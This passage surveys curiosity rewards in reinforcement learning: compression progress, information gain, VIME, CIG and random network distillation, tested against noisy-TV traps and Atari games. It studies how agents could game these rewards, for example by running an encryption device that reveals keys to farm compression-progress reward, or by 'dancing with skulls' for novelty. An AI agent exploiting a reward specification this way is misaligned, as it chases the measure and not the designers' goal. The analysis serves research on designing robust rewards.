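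Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a similar case to Schmidhuber in the questions after the 2009 talk, as he recalls in a 2016 lecture published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He described a device that encrypts a stream of data with a secret key and then reveals the key. The data can be as dull as an endless row of 1s.

This yields even more compression progress than the seed. If the key has 256 bits, a stream of 1,000,000 encrypted 1s shrinks to the key and a few instructions, so the agent saves nearly one bit for every bit it receives. With the seed, it saved two for every three. The maximum is one for one, because an agent can't save more bits than it receives. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, the device would give the agent almost 100,000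 bits of compression progress per second for as long as it ran.

The agent gets the most compression progress by having the device hide the key until the agent has stored the stream, and only then reveal the key. If the agent knew the key in advance, it would encode the stream compactly on arrival, leaving nothing to compress further.

In both versions the agent measures its compression progress correctly, so this is a specification failure. Schmidhuber justifies the reward by arguing that a short explanation of the past usually reflects a regularity that also helps to predict the future. For example, the law of gravity shortens the record of how past apples fell and helps to predict how the next one will fall. A seed shortens only the string it generated and doesn't help the agent predict the next string. The reward measures only the bits saved on past data, and those savings usually come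 with better predictions unless the agent looks for exceptions.

Counting only improvements on fresh observations wouldn't fix this. It would rule out a device that discards each key after revealing it, but another device could use each key for two blocks of data and reveal it between them. The agent's new model would then predict the second block perfectly while its old model could only guess, so the agent would earn a large reward for real progress on fresh data. It could repeat this with each new key.

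Neither Looks nor Yudkowsky reports an agent that did any of this. The argument is about what behaviour would maximise the reward, and an agent has to be fairly capable to get close to that. It has to find or build such a device, and its compressor has to be able to run a general program and detect that the seed generates the string. A small neural network trained to predict the next image would probably miss the connection and treat both as noise.

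### What computing time costs

According to Looks, whether the trick works depends on how the agent weighs computing time and on which programs it can find. He considers three cases.

The trick fails if computing time isn't counted and the agent can use any program that is sure to finish, because the agent can then encode the pseudorandom string without ever seeing the seed. It stores the beginning of the string and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that beginning, then generates the rest. Together these take about 1,000,000 bits. Reading the seed saves no bits, because the program would have found it anyway.

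In the second case, running time counts modestly against a program. Schmidhuber's "speed prior" favours programs that are both short and fast, and a related measure in his 2008 paper adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the running time lowers the total by one bit. Trying all the seeds takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log n. Looks therefore puts the total at about n + log n before the agent reads the seed and about n afterwards. The reward is the difference, log n, which would be only 20 bits for n = 1,000,000.

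But that sum leaves out the stored beginning of the string, which has to be about 1,000,000 bits long to single out one seed. A beginning of 100 bits would leave about 2^999,900 seeds that fit. The search's running time adds another 1,000,020 bits, so the total is about 2,000,020, which is no better than storing the string as it stands. Once the agent has the seed, the total falls to a little over 1,000,000, so the reward is still about 1,000,000 bits. Looks's figure would be roughly right for an agent that could find the best program without searching. That program contains the seed, so it is both short and fast.

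The third case is an agent with limited computing power, which can't try 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ seeds, so the trick works in full. Looks points out that Schmidhuber proposed the principle for exactly these agents, as a way to make good use of their limited computing time. The limits don't have to be tight, either. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any computer to search, but decrypting a stream with a known key is quick. Any agent we could build that can run an ordinary decryption program is therefore exposed, unless it finds a weakness in the cipher.

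### Weighted compression progress

Looks's fix is to weight the data by how much they matter. Progress on the contents of books or images of human faces would count, but progress on a pseudorandom string would not. He calls this "weighted compression progress" and describes it as less elegant than the original but perhaps more practical.

Schmidhuber offered compression progress as an explanation of why people find some things interesting and not others. Repairing it with weights gives up much of this explanation, because the designer has to decide beforehand what is interesting, by hand or perhaps with a language model as the judge. The number of saved bits then measures only how much the agent has learned about it. Looks accepts this for people as well. He argues that even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience, and that only this makes them worth compressing.

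It is also unclear what the weights should apply to. If the agent weights data by how they look on arrival, an encrypted stream looks like noise and earns nothing. But the digits of π also look like noise. They are Schmidhuber's example of data that defeat simple statistical methods even though a very short program generates them, and the agent would get no reward for discovering that program. If the agent instead weights data by what they turn out to contain, the device can encrypt photographs of faces in place of 1s. Faces don't compress as well as a row of 1s, so the agent would earn slightly less per bit, but it would still have a reason to keep the device running.

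A designer could try to exclude data in which the agent deliberately hid a pattern from itself. That might work, but it would be a rule about how the agent got its data, because the designer can't tell from the number of bits saved whether the pattern occurred naturally or the agent planted it.

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply to either version of the counterexample. Yudkowsky's account of the 2009 exchange includes his own question but no answer. Schmidhuber very probably knew of Rayhawk's version too, because Looks thanks both men for discussing the paper with him.

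### Predicting where progress will come from

Schmidhuber returned to the idea in May 2026 with *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), which addresses a different weakness. Compression progress, like learning progress and information gain, can be measured only after the agent has done the work, but an agent choosing what to study next needs a forecast. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress can predict it. Their *Position*, which presents the work for the machine-learning conference ICML, specifies that the expected progress is progress "under further engagement".

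They attach the new object to the agent's compressed history and call the combined string x. They then consider the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. As r grows, slower programs are allowed, and some of them are shorter, so the length of the shortest program falls in a series of drops. Each drop is a breakthrough that more computation makes possible. Someone who has seen the curve of length against r up to a certain point wants to know whether it will drop again.

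Their main result is that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the "stagnation length" s, the distance between the last drop and the present point. The chance is roughly 2⁻ˢ, or about one in a thousand after ten units. The expected amount of further progress falls in the same way. In the theory, the number and size of earlier drops make little difference, which goes against the common practice of following whatever has recently produced the largest gains.

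The formula holds only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so for a string of 1,000,000 bits the stagnation has to be well over 20 units before the bound is informative. The theory measures stagnation on a scale set by the Busy Beaver function, rather than in seconds or steps. This function gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

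The forecast also depends on what kind of world the agent assumes it is in. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

- Under the length prior, all strings of the same length are equally likely. If another drop comes, the expected saving is only about 2 bits.
- Under the algorithmic prior, the world's data come from randomly chosen programs, so simple strings are more common. Further drops are likelier and larger. If the current description is 100 bits above the point the observer has reached on the complexity scale, the expected progress is about 2,500 times what it is under the length prior.
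- Under the speed prior, slow programs are unlikely, and the expected progress is close to zero. If a shorter description existed, a fast program would probably have produced it already.

Nobody can run programs for Busy Beaver times, so they also tested the idea on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. On each, they ran every program up to a certain size for at most 100,000 steps and looked for outputs that several programs produced at different speeds.

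| System | How it computes | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly delete two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Update a row of cells according to their neighbours | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight commands, of which they used seven | About 2.3 billion |

In all three, the average remaining progress fell as more steps passed without progress. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where hardly anything happens quickly. These experiments do test the forecast, but only on very small programs of at most 25 bits or 11 commands.

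The paper doesn't mention Looks, Rayhawk or Yudkowsky, and its results don't remove their counterexample. One reason is that the paper measures effort by how long the shortest program runs, not by how long that program takes to find. For Rayhawk's scrambled string, a program with the seed built in is 1,010,000 bits long and runs quickly. The curve therefore drops by almost 1,000,000 bits after very little running time. By this measure, the string offers a large breakthrough for little effort, even if nobody knows the seed.

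The stagnation rule would not lead an agent away from the device either. Once the agent has the key to one stream, it can expect no further progress on that stream and should drop it. But the paper also recommends tracking how recently the agent made substantial progress on a set of data or tasks. A device that reveals a key every few seconds will always have produced a recent breakthrough, so the rule would favour going back to it. The theorems assume that the object comes at random from one of the three priors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that strings with every possible pattern of drops exist but are rare, and an agent that builds its own source of data can pick the rare ones.

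They consider the objection that an agent should look at what an object is, and not only at the shape of its curve. They answer that knowing the content amounts to choosing a prior. An experienced agent would expect a mathematical proof to keep yielding progress and a noisy recording to stop early. Such a prior only estimates how much progress an object is likely to bring, whereas Looks's weights set how much that progress is worth. An agent with a perfectly accurate prior would therefore still expect a great deal of progress from the encryption device.

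## Does rewarding information gain remove the trap?

An agent earns compression progress from an encryption device because every bit saved in recording the device's output counts. Information gain measures only how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If the agent already knows that a TV is random, another random picture doesn't change those beliefs, so it earns no reward. This removes the original noisy-TV trap for an agent that computes its beliefs exactly and whose hypotheses allow for randomness. But real agents can only approximate their beliefs, and most of what they could learn about the world may be useless.

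### Beliefs before and after

The agent starts with a probability p(θ) for every setting θ of the world's unknown parameters, such as the coin's bias or the switch's rule. After an observation o, Bayes' rule turns this into a new probability p(θ | o). The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

IG = Σ p(θ | o) · ln [ p(θ | o) / p(θ) ]

with an integral in place of the sum if θ is continuous. When the agent first tries a position of the switch, four of its eight rules drop out and the other four rise from 1/8 to 1/4. The gain is ln(0.25/0.125) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Swapping old and new in the formula would give infinity, because the new beliefs assign zero to rules that the old ones allowed.

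Before it acts, the agent can only work with the average gain over the observations it expects. This average equals the mutual information between the next observation and the parameters:

expected IG = H(o) − average over θ of H(o | θ)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the parameters. For the 100-pixel TV both are 69.3 nats, so the difference is zero. The actual gain from every look is also zero, because each picture is equally likely under every θ, so Bayes' rule does not change the agent's beliefs. Learning Progress Monitoring, by comparison, gives small random rewards for noise and relies on them to average out.

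This is the same subtraction that Bhaskara and Wang make when they reward only the error above the floor. Here the agent needs no separate estimate of the floor, because each hypothesis already specifies how random the world is. If the hypotheses are wrong about that randomness, the agent loses its protection against the trap. The table compares three sets of beliefs about the same fair coin.

| What the agent takes to be unknown | Expected gain per flip | Total after 1,000 flips |
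|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it knows the coin is fair | 0 | 0 |
| The coin's bias | About 1/(2n) on the nth flip | About 3 nats |
| A fixed list of outcomes, with every list equally likely | 0.69 nats | 693 nats |

In the last row, the agent believes that the outcomes were fixed in advance in a list and that each flip reveals the next entry. Every flip rules out half of the lists that were still possible, so the agent's information gain equals its surprise and the trap returns in full.

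### The coin and the switch

If the agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely, its uncertainty about the first flip is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 would remain on average if it knew the bias. The expected gain is the difference, 0.19 nats. The 100th flip is worth about 0.005. Averaged over all biases, the total after n flips is

total ≈ ½ ln n − 0.42

which comes to 3.0 nats after 1,000 flips and 6.5 after a million. The reward per flip goes to zero, so information gain meets the weakest standard of escape, but the total has no limit. Under learning progress, the coin could never earn the agent more than 0.25 in squared error, since knowing the bias to a sixth decimal place hardly improves a forecast. Information gain values the sixth decimal place as highly as the first. Each further digit is worth ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and takes about 100 times as many flips as the one before.

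The switch can yield at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the same limit as under a reward for surprise. In general, an agent can't expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty. The coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, with infinitely many digits to learn, so this rule sets no finite limit for the coin. If the agent considered only the 101 biases from 0% to 100% in whole percentages, the coin could yield at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats.

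Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, build on this limit. Their agent, Inq, gives each possible environment a starting probability that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that computes it, at a rate that keeps the total uncertainty finite. Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans for gathering information over the next m steps, for every m. It follows each with a probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to a cap. Because the total amount to learn is finite, the probability of exploring falls to zero, and Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's performance on its task approaches the best possible in any computable environment. The proof requires that Inq does not become ever more farsighted.

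### Knowledge-seeking agents

The main theoretical result on noise is in Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They define an agent, KL-KSA, that has no task and chooses its actions to gather as much information about its environment as it can. It works with any list of possible environments that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including every environment a program could simulate using random numbers. They prove that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids traps it could never leave.

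The second property is a strong one. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an ordinary Bayesian agent learns how well its own policy does but generally not what would have happened had it acted differently. A knowledge-seeker is rewarded for trying actions whose results are uncertain, so it has a reason to keep testing them until it can predict the results. The third property follows from the same motive, since an agent stuck in one place forever has little left to learn. But a knowledge-seeker can avoid only the traps that its beliefs lead it to expect.

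Earlier knowledge-seeking agents maximised entropy, which amounts to seeking surprise. In a world without randomness, this works as well as seeking information gain. If every hypothesis predicts the next observation with certainty, as with the switch, the second term in the formula for expected gain is zero, so surprise and information gain are equal. Once hypotheses can contain randomness, the two can differ. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this in a small grid with a tile next to the agent's starting position that emits random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the KL agent explored the grid normally.

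These agents are mathematical ideals. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker only by revising its answer until it eventually settles on a good one, and nobody can tell when it has. A practical agent needs a much smaller set of hypotheses and a quick way to update its beliefs about them.

### VIME

The best-known practical version is Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*. The agent's model of the world is a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one number for each weight, whereas this one has a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses how unsure the agent is about the weight. Exact beliefs about thousands of weights would be far too costly to compute, because each weight's plausible values depend on all the others. VIME therefore treats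 the weights as independent, which is called a factorised Gaussian approximation, and fits the bell curves to come as close as possible to the exact beliefs. A run works like this:

1. The agent takes an action and stores the state, the action and the next state in a memory of up to 100,000 transitions.
2. It estimates how far this one transition would move the bell curves if the network trained on it alone.
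3. It divides the estimate by a typical value from earlier trajectories.
4. It adds the result, multiplied by a constant η, to the task reward.
5. After a batch of 5,000 steps in most tasks, it trains the network on random samples from the memory and trains the policy on the combined rewards.

For the second step, VIME doesn't retrain the network on every transition. When beliefs move only slightly, the KL divergence grows with the square of the movement, so a second-order approximation is enough:

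KL ≈ ½ λ² · gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the transition pushes the means and standard deviations, H is the curvature of the KL divergence, and λ is a small step size. Because the weights are treated as independent, H reduces to one number for each mean and each standard deviation. For the mean of a weight with standard deviation σ, that number is 1/σ², so the mean contributes ½ λ² σ² g² to the reward. The reward is largest when a transition pushes hard on weights the agent is unsure about.

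To see how the formula handles noise, suppose the agent repeatedly measures one unknown quantity, and each measurement has random error with variance s². After n measurements its uncertainty is σ² = s²/n, and the formula gives an average reward of λ²/(2n). Apart from the constant, this is the same 1/(2n) as for the coin. The noise in each measurement stays the same, so the reward fades only because σ shrinks. If the model assumes too little noise, the reward for every measurement is too high, by a factor of 100 when the true variance is 100 times the assumed one. VIME can therefore have an estimation failure even though it targets the right quantity.

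Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. A car earned +1 for escaping a valley, a cart for swinging a pole upright, and a two-legged "cheetah" for moving forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached these goals, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. They also made progress on a harder task, in which a swimming robot must learn to move before it can collect apples and avoid bombs. On tasks with more frequent rewards, VIME improved results in most cases.

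These results show that information gain can guide exploration, and that it beat prediction error even without a deliberate source of noise. But none of the tasks included anything like a noisy TV, so they don't test whether VIME ignores noise. The networks were also small, with a single layer of 32 units for most tasks. Hou and colleagues consider such methods theoretically appealing but think they require too much computation to scale easily to images, as in Atari games or robotics.

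### What independent weights leave out

Treating the weights as independent can also make an agent lose interest too early. Suppose two unknown numbers each have variance 1, and the agent measures their sum with an error variance of 0.01. This tells it nothing about their difference, whose variance remains 2. Measuring the difference with an error variance of 1 would yield ½ ln 3, or 0.55 nats. But a factorised approximation can't represent knowing the sum without knowing the difference. The best fit gives each number a variance of about 0.01, as if the agent knew both, so the agent expects only 0.01 nats from the second measurement.

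*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) replaced VIME's independent bell curves with a distribution that captures correlations between weights in the same layer. On eight standard datasets, the new distribution gave uncertainty estimates closer to those of a slow, more accurate method than the independent bell curves did. It also made VIME explore considerably more efficiently on all three control tasks tested.

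They also tested their networks in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Better uncertainty estimates did not reliably lead to better results, and choosing the most informative examples sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Information gain measures how much an example reveals about the model's weights, but learning more about the weights does not necessarily lower the model's test error.

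### Does VIME's reward still fade?

In the third step, VIME divides the new KL value by the average of the median KL values from a fixed number of earlier trajectories. Houthooft and colleagues say this emphasises relative differences between observations, and argue that it "accomplishes the same effect" because the variance of the KL values goes to zero once the model has learned everything.

The argument holds for the raw KL values but not for the normalised reward the agent receives. Suppose an agent has flipped a fair coin 10,000 times and divides each KL value by the median from its last 1,000 flips. The next flip yields 0.00005 nats and the median is about 0.000053, so the reward is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the agent keeps flipping. If the spread of the KL values shrinks in proportion to their median, dividing by the median keeps the spread of the rewards constant, and the reward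 never fades.

This matters most when the agent has to weigh exploration against a task. Suppose η is 0.01 and another activity gives a task reward of 0.005 per step. Without the division, each coin flip now gives a reward of 0.0000005, so the agent should turn to the task. With the division, each flip gives about 0.0095, so the agent should keep flipping. Inq's exploration dies out because its probability of exploring depends on the absolute size of the expected gain, which VIME's division removes.

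The division does make late discoveries stand out. If the agent in the example found the switch after 10,000 flips, the first position it tried would earn about 13,000 times the typical value. A designer could keep this benefit and restore the fading by setting a minimum for the divisor, but would have to decide in advance how small a gain is too small to matter.

### Counting the same information twice

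An agent that plans several steps ahead can also overestimate information gain by scoring each step as if it had learned nothing from the earlier ones. Suppose it can spend the next 15 steps either trying the first position of the switch 15 times or trying each of the three positions five times. Repeating a position reveals nothing new, so the first plan is worth 0.69 nats and the second 2.08. But the agent values every try at 0.69 nats under its present beliefs, so it scores both plans at 10.4.

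Conditional Information Gain (CIG), which Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, introduced in May 2026, corrects this. It starts from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ I(w; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D)

The left side is the information that a whole trajectory of T states would provide about the model's parameters w, given the data D collected so far. The right side splits this into one reward per step, and each reward counts only the information that earlier steps would not already have provided.

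Computing these terms exactly is out of reach for large networks, so CIG uses five models trained on the same data as a stand-in for the agent's beliefs. Where their predictions differ, the agent still has something to learn. The reward for step t is

r_t = ln(disagreement at step t + noise level − part explained by earlier steps)

CIG finds the last term by checking whether the models disagree in the same pattern as before. If model 1 predicts too high and model 2 too low at two steps, resolving their disagreement at the first step would largely resolve it at the second.

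With a disagreement of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, a first visit to an uncertain place earns 2.40 more than a step on which the models agree. The extra reward falls to 0.65 on a second visit in the same imagined trajectory and 0.39 on a third. A reward for disagreement alone would be the same each time. Joseph and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to spend every step at one uncertain junction in a maze and neglects unexplored corridors elsewhere.

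If an agent is only trying to learn which of its five models is right, it can gain at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, which is less than the switch offers. A single observation could identify the right model and leave nothing to reward at later steps. CIG avoids this by adding up the disagreement across all the dimensions of a prediction and comparing only these sums between steps. The sum is no longer a strict upper bound on information gain, but it can still distinguish between steps over a trajectory of about 15. In the noisy-TV tests, agents using CIG kept exploring where several older methods failed.

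VIME has the same flaw, but with real steps instead of imagined ones. It compares every transition in a batch with the agent's beliefs from before the batch, so an agent could repeat one informative action thousands of times and receive the full reward each time. CIG corrects for repetition within one trajectory but doesn't change which information is rewarded.

### Where the most information is

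Suppose an agent measures its information gain correctly and has 150 steps. In the last row of the table, the agent doesn't yet know that the TV is fair. It treats each of the 100 pixels separately and considers every bias equally likely.

| Plan for 150 steps | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Try all three positions of the switch, then repeat them | 2.1 nats |
| Flip one coin 150 times | 2.1 nats |
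| Flip ten coins 15 times each | 10.2 nats |
| Flip 150 different coins once each | 29 nats |
| Watch the TV | 210 nats |

The reward doesn't distinguish between the switch, which might open the exit of the maze, and the bias of a pixel, which may not matter to anyone. It is highest where the agent can quickly learn about many unknown parameters. The first look at the TV yields 19.3 nats, and an agent that always took the largest expected gain would look about 70 times before it touched the switch. The agent would then leave the TV, unlike in the original trap, but enough unfamiliar TVs could take up all its time.

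If a machine dispensed a new coin of unknown bias at every step, the agent would learn something about each coin from its first flip. Whether this counts as information gain depends on how the designer sets up the model. If every coin's bias is a parameter, each first flip earns 0.19 nats and the reward never runs out. If the parameters describe only the machine, and the agent already knows that the machine makes coins of every bias equally often, the flips are just noise and earn nothing. The mathematics works either way, so the designer has to decide which facts belong to "how the world works" and which are passing details.

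Rewarding information gain makes the encryption device less attractive but doesn't remove the trap. A 256-bit key contains 177 nats of information however long the stream it encrypts, whereas compression progress grew with the length of the stream. But if the agent's model treats each key as a parameter, the agent earns another 177 nats from every new key, 85 times as much as it can ever earn from the switch.

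Information gain does better in Viteri and colleagues' example of a machine with an alarm. Playing with the display earns no reward, so an agent that values early information even slightly more than late information would inspect the machine. The reward leads to better exploration here because the only thing the agent has to find out is the thing the designer cares about.

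## What does random network distillation fix, and what does it leave?

Information gain requires an agent to keep track of its beliefs about the world, which takes a lot of computation when its observations are images. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this computation by rewarding the agent for observations that look unfamiliar. An agent using RND doesn't get stuck going back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, because both rooms soon look familiar, however unpredictable the crossing is. But an agent can keep finding unfamiliar things to look at without learning anything about how the world works.

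### Copying a random network

The method uses two neural networks. The target network f turns an observation x into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change, so the numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list. The predictor network f̂ learns to produce that list too, and the reward is its squared error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the observation that follows the agent's action. A run repeats these steps:

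1. The agent plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each and computes the reward for every new screen.
2. It divides the rewards by a running estimate of how much its intrinsic returns (sums of future intrinsic reward) vary, which keeps their scale similar from game to game.
3. It trains its policy on the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards.
4. It trains the predictor on about a quarter of the screens it has just seen.

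Burda and colleagues argue that RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error. The target's output depends only on x, so randomness causes no error. The designer can also choose a target that the predictor can copy exactly, for example by giving both networks the same structure, which removes error caused by the model's limits. Too little data and failed optimisation can still cause error.

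RND depends on the predictor not copying the target network perfectly. If training found the target's exact weights, the error would be zero everywhere, and the agent would get no bonus for reaching a new room. Burda and colleagues checked for this by training a predictor mostly on images of the handwritten digit 0, with a varying number of images of another digit, and testing it on new images of that other digit. The error was high when the predictor had seen few examples of the other digit and fell as the number grew, so ordinary training did not copy the target too well. For exploration, what the predictor learns has to carry over to other views of the same room but not to different rooms, and the method does not specify how far it should carry over.

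### The coin, the TV and the switch

Suppose an unfamiliar image earns a reward of 1 and the predictor learns each image perfectly after one look. An agent watching coin flips then earns 1 for the first heads, 1 for the first tails and nothing afterwards, whatever the coin's bias. The ten-channel TV also stops giving reward once the agent has seen all the shows, because RND doesn't involve predicting which show comes next.

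The 100-pixel TV has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures, so the agent will practically never see one twice. The reward fades only if what the predictor learned from old pictures carries over to new ones. In the simplest case, each output of the target is a weighted sum of the 100 pixels. Every look removes about a hundredth of the original error, and the reward reaches zero after 100 looks. If the output also depends on pairs of pixels, there are about 5,000 weights to learn, and with groups of three about 167,000, so the agent could keep watching for that many looks. If the target's outputs for different pictures were unrelated, the reward would stay at its full value forever.

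Real networks lie somewhere in between. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), who use RND successfully in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, concede that it can keep rating random observations as highly novel. RND therefore removes the reward for noise in transitions, but not for endless novelty in observations.

Random network distillation can also give too little reward for exploring the switch. If the agent sees both the lamp and the switch's position, each new position produces a new image, so the agent has a reason to try all three. If it sees only the lamp, it may find "on" at the first position and "off" at the second, and then get no reward for trying the third. The reward depends on what the agent sees, not on which action produced it, so the agent gets no reward for learning how the switch controls the lamp.

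Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, studied infinitely wide networks trained on a fixed set of data. They proved that half of RND's average squared error has the same distribution as the variance among several separately trained networks. This supports the view that RND measures epistemic uncertainty. But in their formula, the variance depends only on which inputs the networks have trained on, not on what they learned to predict from them. The agent's uncertainty is about how some function extends to new inputs, and a new picture of static is a new input like any other. The theorem also doesn't cover data that change as the agent explores.

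Novelty can distract an agent even without noise. *Demystifying* describes a deterministic maze with an added third dimension. The agent could move freely along this dimension, although the start and the goal were both at zero on it. An agent with RND visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, while the goal-directed agent visited about 40%. Whether the extra exploration was wasted depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to map the maze or only to reach the goal.

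### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

The agent that got stuck between two rooms differed from the RND agent only in its prediction task. Both predicted the target network's output for the next screen, but only RND's predictor received that screen as input. In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points and the agent that got stuck averaged 400. The best earlier result in Burda and colleagues' comparison was 3,700, and the average human score was 4,753.

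RND agents trained without any reward from the game still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one found 21. They scored points along the way because an agent needs keys to open the doors to new rooms. But their scores did not stay high, because picking up the same objects soon stopped being novel.

The result shows that removing the reward for unpredictable transitions can make a large difference. It is weaker evidence about endless novelty, because the game has a limited set of rooms and objects and nothing like a screen of static. RND also had trouble with plans whose rewards come late. The first level has six doors and four single-use keys. To finish it, the agent must save two keys for the final doors by leaving two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty behind the final doors was too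 weak an incentive to save the keys. In their main set-up, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduced the value of a new room 300 steps away to 5% of its original level.

Later systems have far exceeded these scores. *Go-Explore* (2019) returned to promising places it had already found, then explored further. It scored 43,763, or 666,474 with added knowledge of the game. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version can beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Mhammedi and Cohan reached 196,312 without added knowledge of the game.

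Their method still uses RND's error, but doesn't train an agent to maximise it. Many copies of the game run in parallel with mostly random actions. When one copy loses a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, and RND's error breaks ties. After the search, an agent learns to play from the best runs. Exploration failed when RND's error wasn't used to break ties. The scores aren't directly comparable with the original RND agent's, because this method has to be able to reset the game to an earlier moment, which that agent could not do. They still suggest that RND is useful for choosing where to search even when it isn't the reward.

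Researchers also still use random network distillation (RND) as a reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to language models learning to solve mathematical problems, using the models' internal activity as RND's input instead of game screens.

### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, and so continue to look novel.

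The reward setup probably contributed. The game's points stop at "game over", but the agent's intrinsic return carries on into the next game. An agent that expects more points therefore has a reason to stay alive. Once it has none left to collect, it loses little more by dying than the time it takes to get back.

It is unclear whether this is a curiosity trap. A skull moving across a room produces a limited variety of screens, which should become more familiar as the agent keeps dancing. Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour but don't report whether the reward was fading. It may have faded slowly, because dying keeps dangerous screens rare. If the agent needs 500 steps to reach a skull and survives for 20 steps beside it, only about 4% of the predictor's training data shows the skull. Dividing the reward by its recent variation could also keep it from fading, as it could in VIME.

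The reward's built-in preference for rare observations explains the dance better. Burda and colleagues charted the reward over one episode and matched its peaks to events in the game. Eight peaks came from narrow escapes, four from lost lives and only two from picking up objects. The largest peak came when the agent first picked up a torch, the sort of discovery a designer hopes for. But the formula doesn't separate discoveries from close calls, so the dance looks like a specification failure, at least once the agent can get past the skull reliably and has nothing left to gain from practice.

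Other designs discourage it. In Mhammedi and Cohan's search, a copy that loses a life is eliminated, however novel its last screen was. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer that learns skills by following slow changes in what it sees, such as those from crossing a room. Two skills it learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also avoided skulls in rooms it had never visited. Wayfarer holds the record on the hardest Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play, although no agent in that comparison earned a positive score in Pitfall!.

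### How fast the reward fades

Whether the dance would eventually have stopped depends on how fast RND's reward fades. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that this rate has no clear definition, because it depends on how the predictor learns. Burda and colleagues controlled it by hand. When they increased the copies of the game from 32 to 128, they began discarding three quarters of the predictor's training data so that the reward wouldn't fade before the policy could learn from it.

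The reward can also differ between states that the agent has visited equally often. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) found uneven rewards before training, when every state was equally new. After training, the rewards did not match the number of visits well. To address this, they used several random targets instead of one.

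Fang and colleagues' method, random distribution distillation (RDD), takes this further. Each time the agent trains on a state, it draws the target at random from a normal distribution with a fixed mean μ and variance σ². The best the predictor can do after n visits is to output the average of the n draws, whose expected squared distance from μ is

σ² / n

The agent's reward is the squared distance between the predictor's output and μ. With an ideal predictor, the reward after 100 visits is therefore a hundredth of what it was after the first. RDD deliberately restores the randomness in the target that RND had removed. The agent has access to μ and measures the predictor's error against it rather than against the latest draw, so this randomness does not create a new noisy TV. With σ² = 0, the method reduces to RND.

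A real predictor isn't ideal, so Fang and colleagues bound the reward by σ²/n plus the squared distance between the real predictor and the ideal one. In general the bound needs a factor of two, because the triangle inequality they use holds for distances, not their squares. The second term still depends on training, so RDD makes it clearer how fast the reward fades but doesn't fully determine the rate.

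RDD scored 8,238 in Montezuma's Revenge, and RND scored 5,494 in the same tests. Burda and colleagues got 8,152 from RND, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up. RDD also scored higher in Private Eye, with 11,223 against RND's 3,318.

A reward that follows visit counts more closely would not help with the TV, however. Suppose σ² is 1, the predictor is ideal and it learns about each image separately. An agent that spends 1,000 steps on one object would earn roughly the following:

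| Object | Different images seen | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 | 13.6 |
| Switch, with its position visible | 3 | 19.2 |
| TV | 1,000 | 1,000 |

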